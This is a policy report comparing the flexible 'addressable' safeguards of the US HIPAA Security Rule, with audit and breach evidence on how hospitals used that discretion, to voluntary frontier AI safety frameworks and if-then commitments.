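# What Flexible Security Rules in US Health Privacy Law Teach About Voluntary AI Safety Commitments

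## Background: health data security law and frontier AI safety frameworks

The HIPAA Security Rule, named after the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996, is the US regulation on protecting electronic health records. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in 2003. Hospitals, insurers and many of their contractors have to follow it. Some of its safeguards are compulsory, but an organisation may decline others if it finds them unreasonable in its own circumstances and writes down why.

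Frontier AI safety frameworks are newer and looser than health data security law. In them, developers of the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set out how they will test a model for dangerous abilities and what protections they will add if they find any. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. As in health care, much depends on the judgment of the organisation that would have to pay for the protections. Health care has worked this way for two decades, long enough for regulators and courts to see some of the results, while AI developers have done so for about three years. The two cases also differ in ways that may matter more than their similarities.

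### The Security Rule

The rule binds health plans, health care clearinghouses (companies that pass data between providers and payers) and any provider that sends health information electronically in a standard transaction such as an insurance claim. It also binds "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for these organisations. HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule* calls all of them "regulated entities", and they can range from a medical transcriptionist to a large cloud provider.

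Regulated entities must protect electronic protected health information (ePHI), which is health information that identifies a person and that an organisation stores or sends electronically. The Security Rule does not cover paper charts or spoken conversations about patients, which fall under a companion regulation, the Privacy Rule. Regulated entities must keep ePHI confidential, prevent anyone from altering or destroying it without authority, and keep it available to authorised staff when they need it. A ransomware attack that locks a hospital's files therefore compromises the availability of ePHI, even if the attacker never reads it. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of HHS, enforces both rules.

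The regulation has two levels of instruction. A *standard* states a general duty, and an *implementation specification* gives more detail on how to meet it. *Technical safeguards*, on the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), has the current wording of the access control standard. This standard requires a regulated entity to let only authorised people and programs into systems that hold ePHI, and it has four specifications. The entity must give each user a unique name or number and have a procedure for getting at records in an emergency, and the regulation labels both "required". It labels the other two, automatic logoff after a period of inactivity and encryption of the data, "addressable". Some standards have no specifications. The audit controls standard, for example, requires the entity to record and examine activity in its systems without specifying how.

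Every regulated entity must meet every standard and implement every required specification. It must also implement each addressable specification that is reasonable and appropriate in its situation. If one is not, the entity must document why and adopt an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. The entity bases this judgment on a mandatory *risk analysis*, its own assessment of the threats to its ePHI. It considers the likelihood and seriousness of those threats, its size, its technical equipment and the cost of the measure. Cost has a firm place among these factors because Congress had told HHS to consider it, along with the needs of small and rural providers.

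HHS added the addressable category after its first draft, which contained 69 mandatory features. According to HHS's *Health Insurance Reform Security Standards* (2003), many commenters found the list too burdensome and asked HHS to make the features optional, while others wanted them removed. HHS refused to remove them. It argued that standards alone would be too general to understand or enforce consistently, and that some measures were so basic that nobody could protect ePHI without them. But it accepted that organisations differed too much in size, equipment and risk for one set of solutions to suit them all, and that detailed instructions might soon be out of date. As a compromise, it marked some specifications as addressable. HHS says the standards do not let organisations make their own rules, "only their own technology choices", a phrase that HHS (2025) repeats in the preamble to its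 latest proposal.

That preamble also gives most of the chronology. Congress passed HIPAA in 1996 and gave HHS 18 months to adopt security standards. HHS published a draft in August 1998 and the final rule in February 2003. Nobody had to comply until April 2005, nearly nine years after the statute passed, and small health plans had a year longer than other organisations. Another HHS agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, enforced the rule at first. In February 2009 the HITECH Act, a law to promote electronic health records, extended the rule directly to business associates, which had previously been bound only by contracts with their clients. HHS transferred enforcement to OCR that July. A revision in January 2013 wrote the HITECH changes into the regulation. In January 2025 HHS proposed to end the distinction between required and addressable specifications, but in July 2026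 the regulation still used both labels.

### Frontier safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Frontier AI safety frameworks include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most center on *if-then commitments*, under which a developer holds back a model that has capability X until safeguard Y is in place. The fullest introduction is the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023.

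Its main example is a model that can coach an ill-intentioned amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The primer describes the amateur as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. It suggests that a model crosses the line, or *capability threshold*, if it gives this person, say, a better than 10 per cent chance of success. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice out of it. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it.

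These commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about AI can accept the same one. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year will expect the safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it is decades away, if it ever comes, will expect to pay for little more than some testing.

The testing is difficult because nobody can run the direct experiment, in which amateurs try to build a real weapon with the model's help. When the primer appeared, developers mostly used easier substitutes, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on those would probably be little help in building a weapon, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous, so a developer can leave a margin and add the safeguards when the results suggest that the threshold is near. In 2024 the best models seemed well short of it. But in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety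 Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

Someone therefore has to decide whether the model is dangerous enough to need the safeguard, and then whether the safeguard is good enough. In a purely voluntary framework, the company makes both decisions and also writes the threshold. This gives it much more freedom than a hospital has. A hospital that decides against automatic logoff departs from a text HHS wrote, whereas an AI company writes its own text and can revise it. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that works on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, while HHS has revised the Security Rule once in more than twenty years.

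### Where the frameworks came from

The first joint promises were vaguer than this. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The announcement, preserved in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), includes security testing before release, partly by independent experts, and investment in protecting unreleased model weights. It does not specify what the companies would do if testing revealed a danger. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, pointed out that the companies had not said how test results would affect the decision to release a model.

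Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* highlights the company's commitment to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever their abilities exceed what its safety procedures can handle. The concept came from METR, then called ARC Evals, which explained it a week later in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR's paper says a developer should state which abilities it can handle safely with its present protections, how it will test for abilities beyond those, and what it will do if it finds them, up to pausing development. The developer should also give outsiders a way to check that it keeps these commitments.

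METR's proposal already included an exception. If a reckless competitor would not stop, METR thought a cautious developer could in some cases reasonably continue too, after it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. The addressable specification similarly lets an organisation depart from the stated safeguard if it gives its reasons, but a hospital only has to keep those reasons on file, whereas METR wanted the developer to announce the departure.

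The practice spread, at least on paper, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company sets its own thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explains how it will stay below them. The thresholds should reflect input from "trusted actors", including home governments where appropriate. If a company cannot stay below its thresholds, it promises "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy the model at all.

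Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, ten months after the Paris summit, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to that month's edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Nine of the twelve documents contained capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, as having published nothing. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Eight of the twenty companies had therefore not fulfilled, or had only partly fulfilled, the promise to publish, which is about the easiest part of the Seoul text to check.

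The people who designed these commitments planned from the start for them to become mandatory. This report uses *hardening* to mean the change from a voluntary or discretionary commitment to a mandatory one. METR wrote in 2023 that voluntary commitments would be insufficient to contain the risks, and that it did not intend its policies as a substitute for regulation. In the Carnegie Endowment primer's scenario, regulators would take over the commitments that had worked in practice, perhaps within about two years. Under the September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies' promises to the government were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

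Some voluntary AI safety commitments have become legal requirements. A California statute in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes related measures in New York and the European Union. But in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most initiatives to manage AI risk were still voluntary.

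The Security Rule is binding law, and most AI safety commitments are not. A hospital that ignores the rule violates a federal regulation, and OCR can investigate and penalise it. A company that drops a promise from a voluntary framework may face embarrassment, but it usually breaks no rule except its own. This difference makes it harder to apply lessons from the Security Rule to AI commitments. If health organisations judged their own safeguards badly even with a regulator behind them, that would be a bad sign for companies with no regulator. If they judged well, the regulator might be the reason. The health sector's experience is still relevant because, under both arrangements, the organisation that pays for a safeguard also judges whether it is necessary.

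## What an addressable specification requires

The choice about an addressable specification comes from one short paragraph of the Security Rule, 45 CFR 164.306(d)(3). eCFR's *Security standards* gives the wording in force on 10 August 2026. For each addressable specification, a regulated entity goes through these steps:

1. It assesses whether the specification is a reasonable and appropriate safeguard in its own environment, considering how much the measure would probably help to protect ePHI.
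2. If the specification is reasonable and appropriate, the entity must implement it.
3. If it is not, the entity must document why.
4. The entity must then implement an equivalent alternative, if that is reasonable and appropriate.

The "if" in the last step allows an entity to adopt neither measure. If it finds the alternative unreasonable too, this paragraph of the rule requires only the written explanation. HHS meant to allow this. Its *Health Insurance Reform* (2003), which published the final rule with the department's reasons, lists implementing neither the specification nor a substitute as one of the possible outcomes.

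The entity must still meet the standard to which the specification belongs. For example, one addressable specification calls for procedures to set up and change each user's access. HHS describes a small practice that adopts neither these procedures nor an alternative. Its members are all equally responsible for the patient records and have the same access, so the practice may not need such procedures and can explain in writing how it meets the standard without them.

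The safeguard in that example would serve no purpose, but the regulation also lets an entity decline a safeguard that would do some good, if the entity decides that it and every substitute would cost too much. The standard would then be the only protection left, and some standards require more than others. An entity that declined both specifications for sending data over a network would still need some other technical measure against interception. An entity that declined all four specifications on security training would still have to run a training programme, but the rule would specify very little about what to teach.

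HHS has since described the rule more strictly, writing in its 2025 proposal that entities had never been free to decide that implementing a standard or specification was itself unreasonable. This is hard to reconcile with the 2003 list of outcomes, or with a guidance page that HHS last reviewed in December 2022, which still includes "neither" among the choices. HHS's advisory committee evidently thought this choice existed, since it recommended in 2022 that the department remove it.

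### The factors and the written record

The rule does not define "reasonable and appropriate". It lists four factors that an entity must consider, without weighting them: its size and capabilities, its technical equipment, the cost of the measure and the risk to ePHI. The first three concern the organisation and its budget, and only the last concerns the danger to patients' data. In 2003 HHS said that cost did not free anyone from the duty to have adequate security, but it promised only that ePHI would be "as protected as is feasible for that entity". The same patient's record may therefore get weaker protection at a poor clinic than at a rich hospital, even if both comply with the rule.

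HHS explained in 2003 that an entity using an alternative must record its decision not to implement the specification, its reasons and the alternative it chose. If it adopts neither the specification nor an alternative, it must record how it is meeting the standard instead. Later HHS guidance adds that the record should include the factors the entity considered and the results of the risk assessment behind the decision.

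An entity has some discretion over encryption, but the documentation requirements are mandatory. It must keep the record for six years from the date the record was created or last in effect, whichever is later. It must make the record available to the staff who carry out the procedures and review it periodically. The Security Rule does not require the entity to publish the record or send it to HHS for approval.

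### How much of the rule is addressable

eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* includes the rule's own appendix, a table of its safeguards. It lists 14 required specifications and 22 addressable ones, counting one whose label is missing from the table but appears in the body of the rule.

| Type of safeguard | Required | Addressable | Examples of required | Examples of addressable |
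|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | 10 | 11 | Risk analysis, data backup plan | Protection from malicious software, password management |
| Physical | 2 | 6 | Removing ePHI from media before re-use | Facility security plan, maintenance records |
| Technical | 2 | 5 | Unique user identification | Encryption, automatic logoff |

Six other standards have no separate specifications and are themselves mandatory. One requires naming an official responsible for security.

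The required specifications tend to concern planning and procedure. An entity must have a disaster recovery plan and a policy for punishing staff who break the security rules, but it may choose not to encrypt anything if it can justify that choice. HHS says it chose 13 of the required specifications based on the advice of federal security experts, accepted industry practice and a 1997 National Research Council report. Risk analysis has to be required, because without it an entity would have no basis for its other 22 decisions.

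### Two organisations decide whether to encrypt laptops

HHS's *Is the use of encryption mandatory in the Security Rule?* answers "No" and then restates the test. An imaginary case makes it easier to see how the test works in practice.

Suppose a clinic has two doctors, a receptionist and no IT staff. Each doctor takes home a laptop at night that holds copies of patient records. The clinic's risk analysis should quickly identify the main danger, which is that someone steals a laptop from a car and reads 3,000 patients' records. A login password may not prevent this, since a thief can remove an unencrypted drive and read it on another computer.

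In 2005 the clinic might have had a fair case against encryption. It might have needed to buy separate software and pay someone to install it, and a mistake could have locked the doctors out of their records. By 2025, according to HHS, most software came with encryption, and affordable tools existed for the rest. If the clinic can now turn it on by paying for one visit from a technician, encryption is reasonable and appropriate, and the clinic must adopt it.

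The wording of the test is the same in both years, but the result is different. This is a strength of the addressable category, since a duty can become stricter as technology gets cheaper without HHS amending the rule. But it only works if organisations repeat the assessment. The rule requires them to review their security measures and modify them as needed, so the clinic could not rely on a memo from 2005 forever.

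Now suppose a large hospital has 4,000 laptops and a security department. For almost all of them it reaches the same answer as the clinic, and it uses central software to turn on encryption and store the recovery keys. But 40 of the laptops control old scanners, and the manufacturer will stop supporting a scanner if anyone changes the software on its laptop. A broken scanner could leave doctors without images they need, and the rule protects the availability of ePHI as well as its confidentiality. The hospital may reasonably decide against encrypting those 40. It still needs an equivalent alternative if a reasonable one exists. It could bolt the laptops down in locked rooms, move the images to a secure server every night and delete the local copies. So here the larger and richer organisation is the one that needs an exception. (Whether an organisation that encrypts only some of its devices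 has "implemented" the specification is a separate question, which a federal appeals court considered in a case about the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center.)

A different clinic might justify adopting neither measure. Suppose its laptops display records stored by an outside company without saving them. The clinic would have to check this, because browsers and e-mail programs often save files that users forget about. If the check found no ePHI on the laptops, encrypting them would protect none. To justify its decision, the clinic could record that finding and explain how its logins meet the access control standard.

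To be sound, the hospital's written justification should identify the 40 laptops and give the relevant risk analysis results, such as how many images each laptop holds and who can enter the rooms. It should also include the manufacturer's refusal and the price of new scanners, and explain why locked rooms and nightly deletion would protect the images about as well as encryption. A careful hospital would add a date for reviewing the decision. An investigator could check each of these claims and might still disagree with the conclusion.

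An empty justification might read: "Encryption is not reasonable and appropriate for this organisation because of its cost." This leaves out the price, an estimate of the risk, any alternative, and how the hospital meets the standard. Any organisation could write the same sentence about any safeguard. It plainly falls short of what HHS described in 2003 and in its guidance. But the regulation itself requires an entity only to "document why", and HHS's guidance database carries a notice that its contents lack the force of law. An organisation that wants to do the minimum therefore has some room to argue that one sentence is enough.

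### Addressable, optional and voluntary

In 2025 HHS wrote that, judging from OCR's investigations and contacts with regulated entities, organisations were misreading "addressable" as "optional". An organisation must assess an addressable measure and adopt it if it is reasonable and appropriate, whereas it can simply ignore an optional one. Many commenters on the 1998 draft asked HHS to make automatic logoff optional, but HHS made it addressable instead. The difference is clear in law but less clear in daily practice, because the organisation does its own assessment and may never have to show it to anyone.

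Whether a commitment is voluntary is a separate question, which depends on who imposed it. A hospital cannot withdraw from the Security Rule, so it makes its choices about addressable specifications within a legal duty. An AI company with a purely voluntary safety framework can promise in absolute terms to pause development, but the promise is still voluntary because the company can rewrite it.

Addressable specifications also differ from performance standards, which state a result and leave the method open. Many of the Security Rule's general standards are close to performance standards. If the access control standard stood alone, for example, a hospital could choose any effective method of keeping unauthorised people out and would not have to explain why it didn't choose encryption. The addressable specification makes encryption the default, so the hospital has to give a reason for not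 using it. And if encryption is reasonable and appropriate, the hospital must adopt it even if it could have met the standard another way.

The approach most similar to an addressable specification may be "comply or explain", best known from British corporate governance, in which a listed company either follows a code or tells its shareholders why it has not. The Security Rule is stricter about what an organisation must do. The organisation must adopt a safeguard if it is reasonable, and if it is not, may still have to adopt an equivalent alternative. But shareholders can read a company's explanation and sell their shares if they dislike it, while patients have no such access to a hospital's reasons for leaving its laptops unencrypted. The rule relies on a regulator to request and read those reasons.

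### Why HHS created the category and kept it

HHS's decision on encryption shows how far it applied its two main reasons for flexibility, the variety of organisations and the pace of technology. The 1998 draft would have required encryption on open networks, including the internet and dial-up telephone lines. According to HHS, the overwhelming majority of commenters on this point wanted encryption required only on the internet, if at all. They argued that dial-up lines had very few known security breaches, and that encryption could be expensive and slow processing.

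HHS agreed about dial-up lines, but it also made encryption addressable for internet transmissions, because small and rural providers still had no simple way to encrypt e-mail to patients across different systems. This problem was real in 2003 but narrow, and HHS could have made an exception for e-mail to patients. Instead it gave every hospital and insurer the same discretion over every kind of transmission, while encouraging them to consider encryption, particularly on the internet.

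Changing technology is also not enough to justify leaving encryption addressable. HHS declined to name a minimum strength of encryption because advances in code-breaking would soon make it obsolete. That is a good reason not to write a particular algorithm into a regulation, but a regulator can require encryption without naming one. The 2025 proposal does so, referring only to "prevailing cryptographic standards". The drawback is that the proposal points to outside standards without naming any, as the EHR Association, a trade group for makers of health record software, complains in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026).

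Some commenters on the 1998 draft objected to the whole approach because they thought it left the real standards to the organisations' discretion, at the expense of patients' privacy. HHS replied in 2003 that the overwhelming majority of commenters supported its approach and that the rule still clearly required adequate security. That support is weak evidence against the objection, because the commenters included hospitals, insurers and professional associations, which had an interest in keeping the choice for themselves.

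HHS could have reconsidered addressable specifications when it revised the rule in 2013, though it had not planned to. Its earlier proposals had not included making encryption a required specification, and Becker's ASC's *Omnibus HIPAA Final Rule Will Not Mandate Encryption of Personal Health Information* quotes Susan McAndrew, a deputy director at OCR, explaining that HHS would have to go through public notice and comment before making that change. One commenter did ask HHS to drop the "addressable" label, arguing that it made the rule ambiguous. In HHS's *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013), the department declined because it wanted the rule to remain flexible enough for organisations of different types and sizes, but it did not discuss whether those organisations understood the label.

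## How well organisations complied, and whether discretion was the cause

In 2025, HHS complained that organisations were reading "addressable" as "optional". It was also concerned that some treated a whole standard as optional if it had an addressable specification, and that organisations focused mainly on the cost of a safeguard and too little on the risk to patients' data.

If discretion caused the poor security, the remedy is to remove it, and AI companies' voluntary commitments should probably become firm requirements soon. But if organisations neglect mandatory safeguards just as badly as flexible ones, rewording the rules will achieve much less.

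HHS does not say how many entities misread the rule. It relies on the experience of OCR, which mostly deals with organisations after a breach or a complaint, so OCR is unlikely to notice a hospital that declined a safeguard for a good reason and never had a breach. And an investigator who finds unencrypted laptops and no written justification may not be able to tell whether the hospital misread the rule or simply neglected to encrypt them.

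### The 2016–17 audits

Audits are better evidence because the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) does not wait for something to go wrong before it picks an organisation. In 2016 and 2017 it audited 166 *covered entities* (health care providers, health plans and clearinghouses) and 41 of their business associates. OCR's *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) explains that OCR drew the covered entities at random from groups sorted by type, size and location, and checked whether it was already investigating any of them. Most of the covered entities were health care providers, and more than half of those were practitioners rather than hospitals or pharmacies.

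OCR reviewed compliance remotely. Each organisation had ten business days to upload documents, which OCR rated from 1 (in compliance) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt). It checked 103 of the covered entities on privacy and breach notification. It checked the other 63, and all 41 business associates, on two Security Rule specifications, the risk analysis and *risk management*, which means adopting enough security measures to reduce the risks to a reasonable and appropriate level. Both specifications are required, so organisations cannot decline them.

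| Duty | Organisations audited | Rated 1 or 2 (met fully or substantially) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | 63 covered entities | 9 (14%) |
| Risk analysis | 41 business associates | 7 (17%) |
| Risk management | 63 covered entities | 4 (6%) |
| Risk management | 41 business associates | 5 (12%) |
| Giving patients access to their records | 103 covered entities | 11 (11%) |
| Content of letters about breaches | 103 covered entities | 29 (28%) |
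| Content of the privacy notice | 103 covered entities | 36 (35%) |
| Sending letters about breaches on time | 103 covered entities | 73 (71%) |
| Posting the privacy notice online | 103 covered entities | 75 (73%) |

On risk management, 94 per cent of covered entities and 88 per cent of business associates failed. The samples are small. The 14 per cent for risk analysis is 9 of 63 organisations, and the true share among all covered entities could easily be 8 or 25 per cent, but sampling error could not plausibly make it a majority.

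Some of the failures were crude. As proof of a risk analysis, some organisations sent OCR a document about pharmacy fraud or a page on which employees had signed a code of conduct. Others sent template manuals with no sign that anyone had adapted or used them. Providers commonly sent records of a security vendor's work but no analysis explaining why the vendor was doing it. OCR also found that some organisations thought buying a security product satisfied the whole rule.

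The strongest evidence against blaming discretion is that most of the audited organisations did not meet these specifications, even though they have been "required" under the Security Rule since 2003. In some cases OCR found that an organisation had included encryption in its own plan for reducing risks but had not carried it out, or had taken too long. An organisation that plans to encrypt has presumably decided that encryption is reasonable and appropriate, which makes it compulsory under the rule. Misreading "addressable" cannot explain why the organisation then failed to follow its plan.

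A good objection to this argument is that risk analysis and risk management, though mandatory, are vague. The rule requires an "accurate and thorough" assessment without saying how long or detailed it should be, and the risk management specification also uses the phrase "reasonable and appropriate". An organisation might fail at open-ended duties like these and still obey a plain instruction to encrypt its laptops.

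The privacy results only partly support this objection. The rules list what a privacy notice must contain, and HHS publishes a model that anyone can copy, yet only about a third of covered entities had a notice that substantially met the requirements. They did much better at posting the notice on their websites and sending breach letters on time. Those are single acts that a patient or an official can easily check, which may be why organisations did them. If so, requiring encryption would work better than requiring a risk analysis has, provided that somebody checks.

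The audits also measured paperwork, so a clinic with good security but poor records would have failed, while poor security might have gone unnoticed if the records were good. Of the 56 organisations that responded to OCR's draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misunderstood the law or the request for documents. OCR did not audit any addressable specifications, so nobody can use the results to compare compliance with required and addressable ones. HHS's inspector general later criticised the audits as too narrow.

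Discretion was not working as HHS had designed it. Organisations were supposed to base every decision about an addressable specification on a risk analysis, but six out of seven covered entities in the sample could not produce an adequate one. If they declined any safeguards, they did so without knowing much about the risk. Making the safeguards mandatory would avoid this problem, but so would getting organisations to do the risk analysis that is already mandatory.

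Little had changed by 2024. The HIPAA Journal's *OCR Reports to Congress on HIPAA Compliance and Data Breaches in 2024* lists the areas in which OCR most often found violations after breaches: risk analysis, risk management, reviewing system activity, audit controls, and verifying the identity of users. All five are mandatory, and they may appear most often partly because violations of mandatory rules are easier to prove. A missing risk analysis is a plain violation, whereas to challenge a decision not to encrypt, OCR has to argue about what was reasonable.

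### Encryption, and the reward for using it

HHS cites a 2021 survey of health care cybersecurity professionals in which only half said their organisations encrypted data in transit across the whole enterprise. HHS treats this as a failure to comply, but some of the other organisations may have encrypted most of their traffic, or adopted an equivalent alternative and recorded why. It is hard to believe that half of all organisations had a good reason not to encrypt everything eighteen years after HHS issued the rule, but the survey does not show how many did.

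*Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) provides better data from the rule's early years. It followed 4,325 US hospitals from 2005 to 2008 using an annual industry survey. By 2008, 57 per cent of hospitals reported using encryption. The paper compares this with a survey of IT professionals across many industries, in which 43 per cent of businesses encrypted their databases. The surveys used different questions, and the hospital survey did not measure how much each hospital encrypted. But hospitals do not seem to have been behind other businesses, even though they were free to decline encryption if they could justify it.

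A companion regulation, the Breach Notification Rule, also gave organisations a reason to encrypt that was unrelated to the word "addressable". It requires them to tell patients, HHS and sometimes the news media about a breach of "unsecured" health information. Properly encrypted data does not count as unsecured if the key is safe, so a hospital that loses an encrypted laptop usually does not have to notify anyone. The federal duty to notify dates from the HITECH Act of 2009, but many states already had similar laws, and most of those exempted encrypted data.

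Miller and Tucker used these state laws to test whether the exemption affected hospitals' use of encryption. In states that exempted all encrypted data, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38 per cent before the law to 52 per cent after it. In states without a blanket exemption, the share rose only from 50 to 54 per cent. As a check, they looked at states whose notification laws left out organisations already covered by HIPAA. The exemption should not have mattered to hospitals in those states, and adoption rose by about the same amount with or without it.

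The Security Rule gave hospitals the same discretion in all of these states, but the reward for encryption differed, and hospitals responded to it. So discretion alone does not determine the level of encryption in health care, and a regulator can raise that level without removing the choice.

Whether this protected patients is less clear. Miller and Tucker found that hospitals with encryption had publicised data losses more often than those without. A hospital had about a 1.9 per cent chance of such a loss in any year, and encryption was associated with an increase of 0.4 percentage points, after they allowed for the hospital's size, finances and other technology. When they used the state exemptions to isolate the hospitals that had encrypted because of the law, the estimate grew to 1.5 points. The increase came from lost equipment and fraud by insiders. Encryption does not stop fraud by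 employees who have legitimate access, and Miller and Tucker suggest that staff may take less care of a laptop if they think nobody else can read it. In one case from 2006, a thief took a laptop with the records of 28,400 patients from a nurse's car. The data was encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

The study counts publicised losses, which volunteers collected largely from news reports, and does not measure how much harm followed, so it does not show that encryption is harmful. Miller and Tucker think encryption very likely limits the damage when someone steals data. But they suggest that hospitals that encrypt to earn a legal exemption may do it less thoroughly than hospitals that want to protect their data. Hospitals that encrypt because a mandate requires it could do the same.

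### What the rise in breaches can show

HHS's case for changing the rule relies heavily on the number of breaches. According to its proposal, reported breaches doubled between 2018 and 2023, and the number of people affected rose more than tenfold. Reports of hacking and of ransomware each rose by about 260 per cent.

These figures depend on how HHS counts. According to the proposal, large breaches (those involving at least 500 people) affected over 160 million people in 2023, while OCR's reports to Congress give a figure of about 113 million. The two probably differ mainly because the reports to Congress assign each breach to the year it happened, and organisations often report a breach the year after. Growth rates shift for similar reasons, so "doubled" is about as precise a description as the data support.

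The choice of starting year matters even more. In OCR's reports to Congress, as summarised by The HIPAA Journal, large breaches rose by 61 per cent in 2020 alone, to 656. There were 732 in 2023, but the 2024 total of 663 was only 1 per cent higher than in 2020. The required and addressable labels stayed the same throughout, so they cannot by themselves explain a sudden jump followed by four fairly flat years.

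The number of people affected reached about 243 million in 2024, but one attack, on Change Healthcare, accounted for some 192 million of them. Change is a clearinghouse that handles claims and payments for much of the US health system, and surveys by providers' organisations suggest that the attack affected an overwhelming majority of providers. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 51 million, less than half the 2023 total.

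The attack on Change Healthcare is weak evidence that addressable specifications were to blame. HHS seems to be referring to this attack when it writes that a large covered entity, according to its chief executive, had not deployed *multi-factor authentication* everywhere. This requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. The current Security Rule does not mention it. The rule's mandatory standard on verifying users' identity has no specifications and leaves the method to the organisation. Organisations therefore had discretion, but it came from the generality of the standard, and deleting the word "addressable" from the rule would not have removed it.

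Much else changed while breaches were rising. Fewer than 10 per cent of hospitals had even a basic electronic record system in 2008, and almost 84 per cent did by 2015. The share of office-based doctors using telemedicine rose from 15 per cent in 2018–19 to 87 per cent in 2021. There was far more ePHI to steal, on systems connected to one another. The attackers changed as well. In Miller and Tucker's data, hacking accounted for 2 per cent of publicised medical breaches, and most of the rest involved lost or stolen equipment. In 2024 hacking and other IT incidents accounted for 81 per cent of large breaches and nearly all of the people affected.

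None of this rules out discretion as a cause. A safeguard that a hospital could reasonably skip in 2005 may be badly needed now, so the same freedom could do more harm as attacks get worse. But every regulated entity in the country has had that freedom, so there is no comparison group. HHS also has not changed encryption from "addressable" to "required", so researchers cannot compare the periods before and after such a change.

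### Voluntary and mandated security in hospitals

The closest thing to a comparison comes from research on why hospitals buy security. *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson, 2013) describes a study of 2,386 US hospitals over five years. The full version, *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014), estimates how breach rates varied with a hospital's spending and characteristics. Hospitals that invested before they had a breach later had fewer breaches than those that invested in response to one.

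Kwon and Johnson also found that proactive investment was less effective where the law put pressure on hospitals, and concluded that voluntary investment has more impact than involuntary investment. In one version of their model, each extra unit of proactive spending was associated with a breach rate about 4 per cent lower without such a law and about 1 per cent lower with one.

The same model also links the law itself to far fewer breaches, which weakens the argument against mandates. For a hospital with no security spending, the estimated breach rate was almost 80 per cent lower under a law. Hospitals under legal pressure may spend mainly to satisfy the law, or the law may already have prevented the easy breaches, leaving fewer for further spending to prevent. The results fit both explanations. Well-run hospitals may also both invest early and avoid breaches for other reasons. The Security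 Rule applied to all of these hospitals, so the study compares more legal pressure with less, not required specifications with addressable ones.

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation that fits the audits better. The study covers more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. It separates "substantive" adopters, which build a technology into their daily work, from "symbolic" adopters, which acquire it largely to look respectable to regulators, owners or other hospitals. Security investments reduced breaches only among the substantive adopters, and only after some time. The symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older and for-profit, and to belong to smaller hospital groups.

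Angst and colleagues inferred the symbolism rather than observing it directly. They sorted hospitals by how their likelihood of a breach changed over the years and used theory to help interpret the groups, so "symbolic" may partly be a name for hospitals that kept having breaches. They also made the debatable choice to record a breach for every hospital in a group when the group had one, which gave them 515 hospitals with breaches for 2005–2010, compared with Kwon and Johnson's 234.

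Even so, the template manuals that organisations sent to OCR look like symbolic adoption. Hospitals seeking federal payments for using electronic records had to attest that they met certain conditions, including a security risk analysis. Organisations often gave OCR's auditors the documents they had kept for this purpose, which covered only the certified record system and ignored ePHI held elsewhere. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders. An earlier study of 243 hospitals, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), treated compliance and protection as separate outcomes and found that security resources affected them differently. A regulator who makes a safeguard mandatory can expect more compliance, but may get less protection than the compliance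 figures suggest.

### Cost, old systems and inattention

HHS gives several other reasons for weak security. Many organisations have thin operating margins and moved to electronic records quickly. They also face limited competition and have a stable base of customers, so they may not lose many patients over poor security. In the 2021 survey that HHS cites on encryption, 73 per cent of respondents said they had legacy operating systems, old software whose flaws manufacturers often no longer fix. Small and rural providers also struggle to hire security experts.

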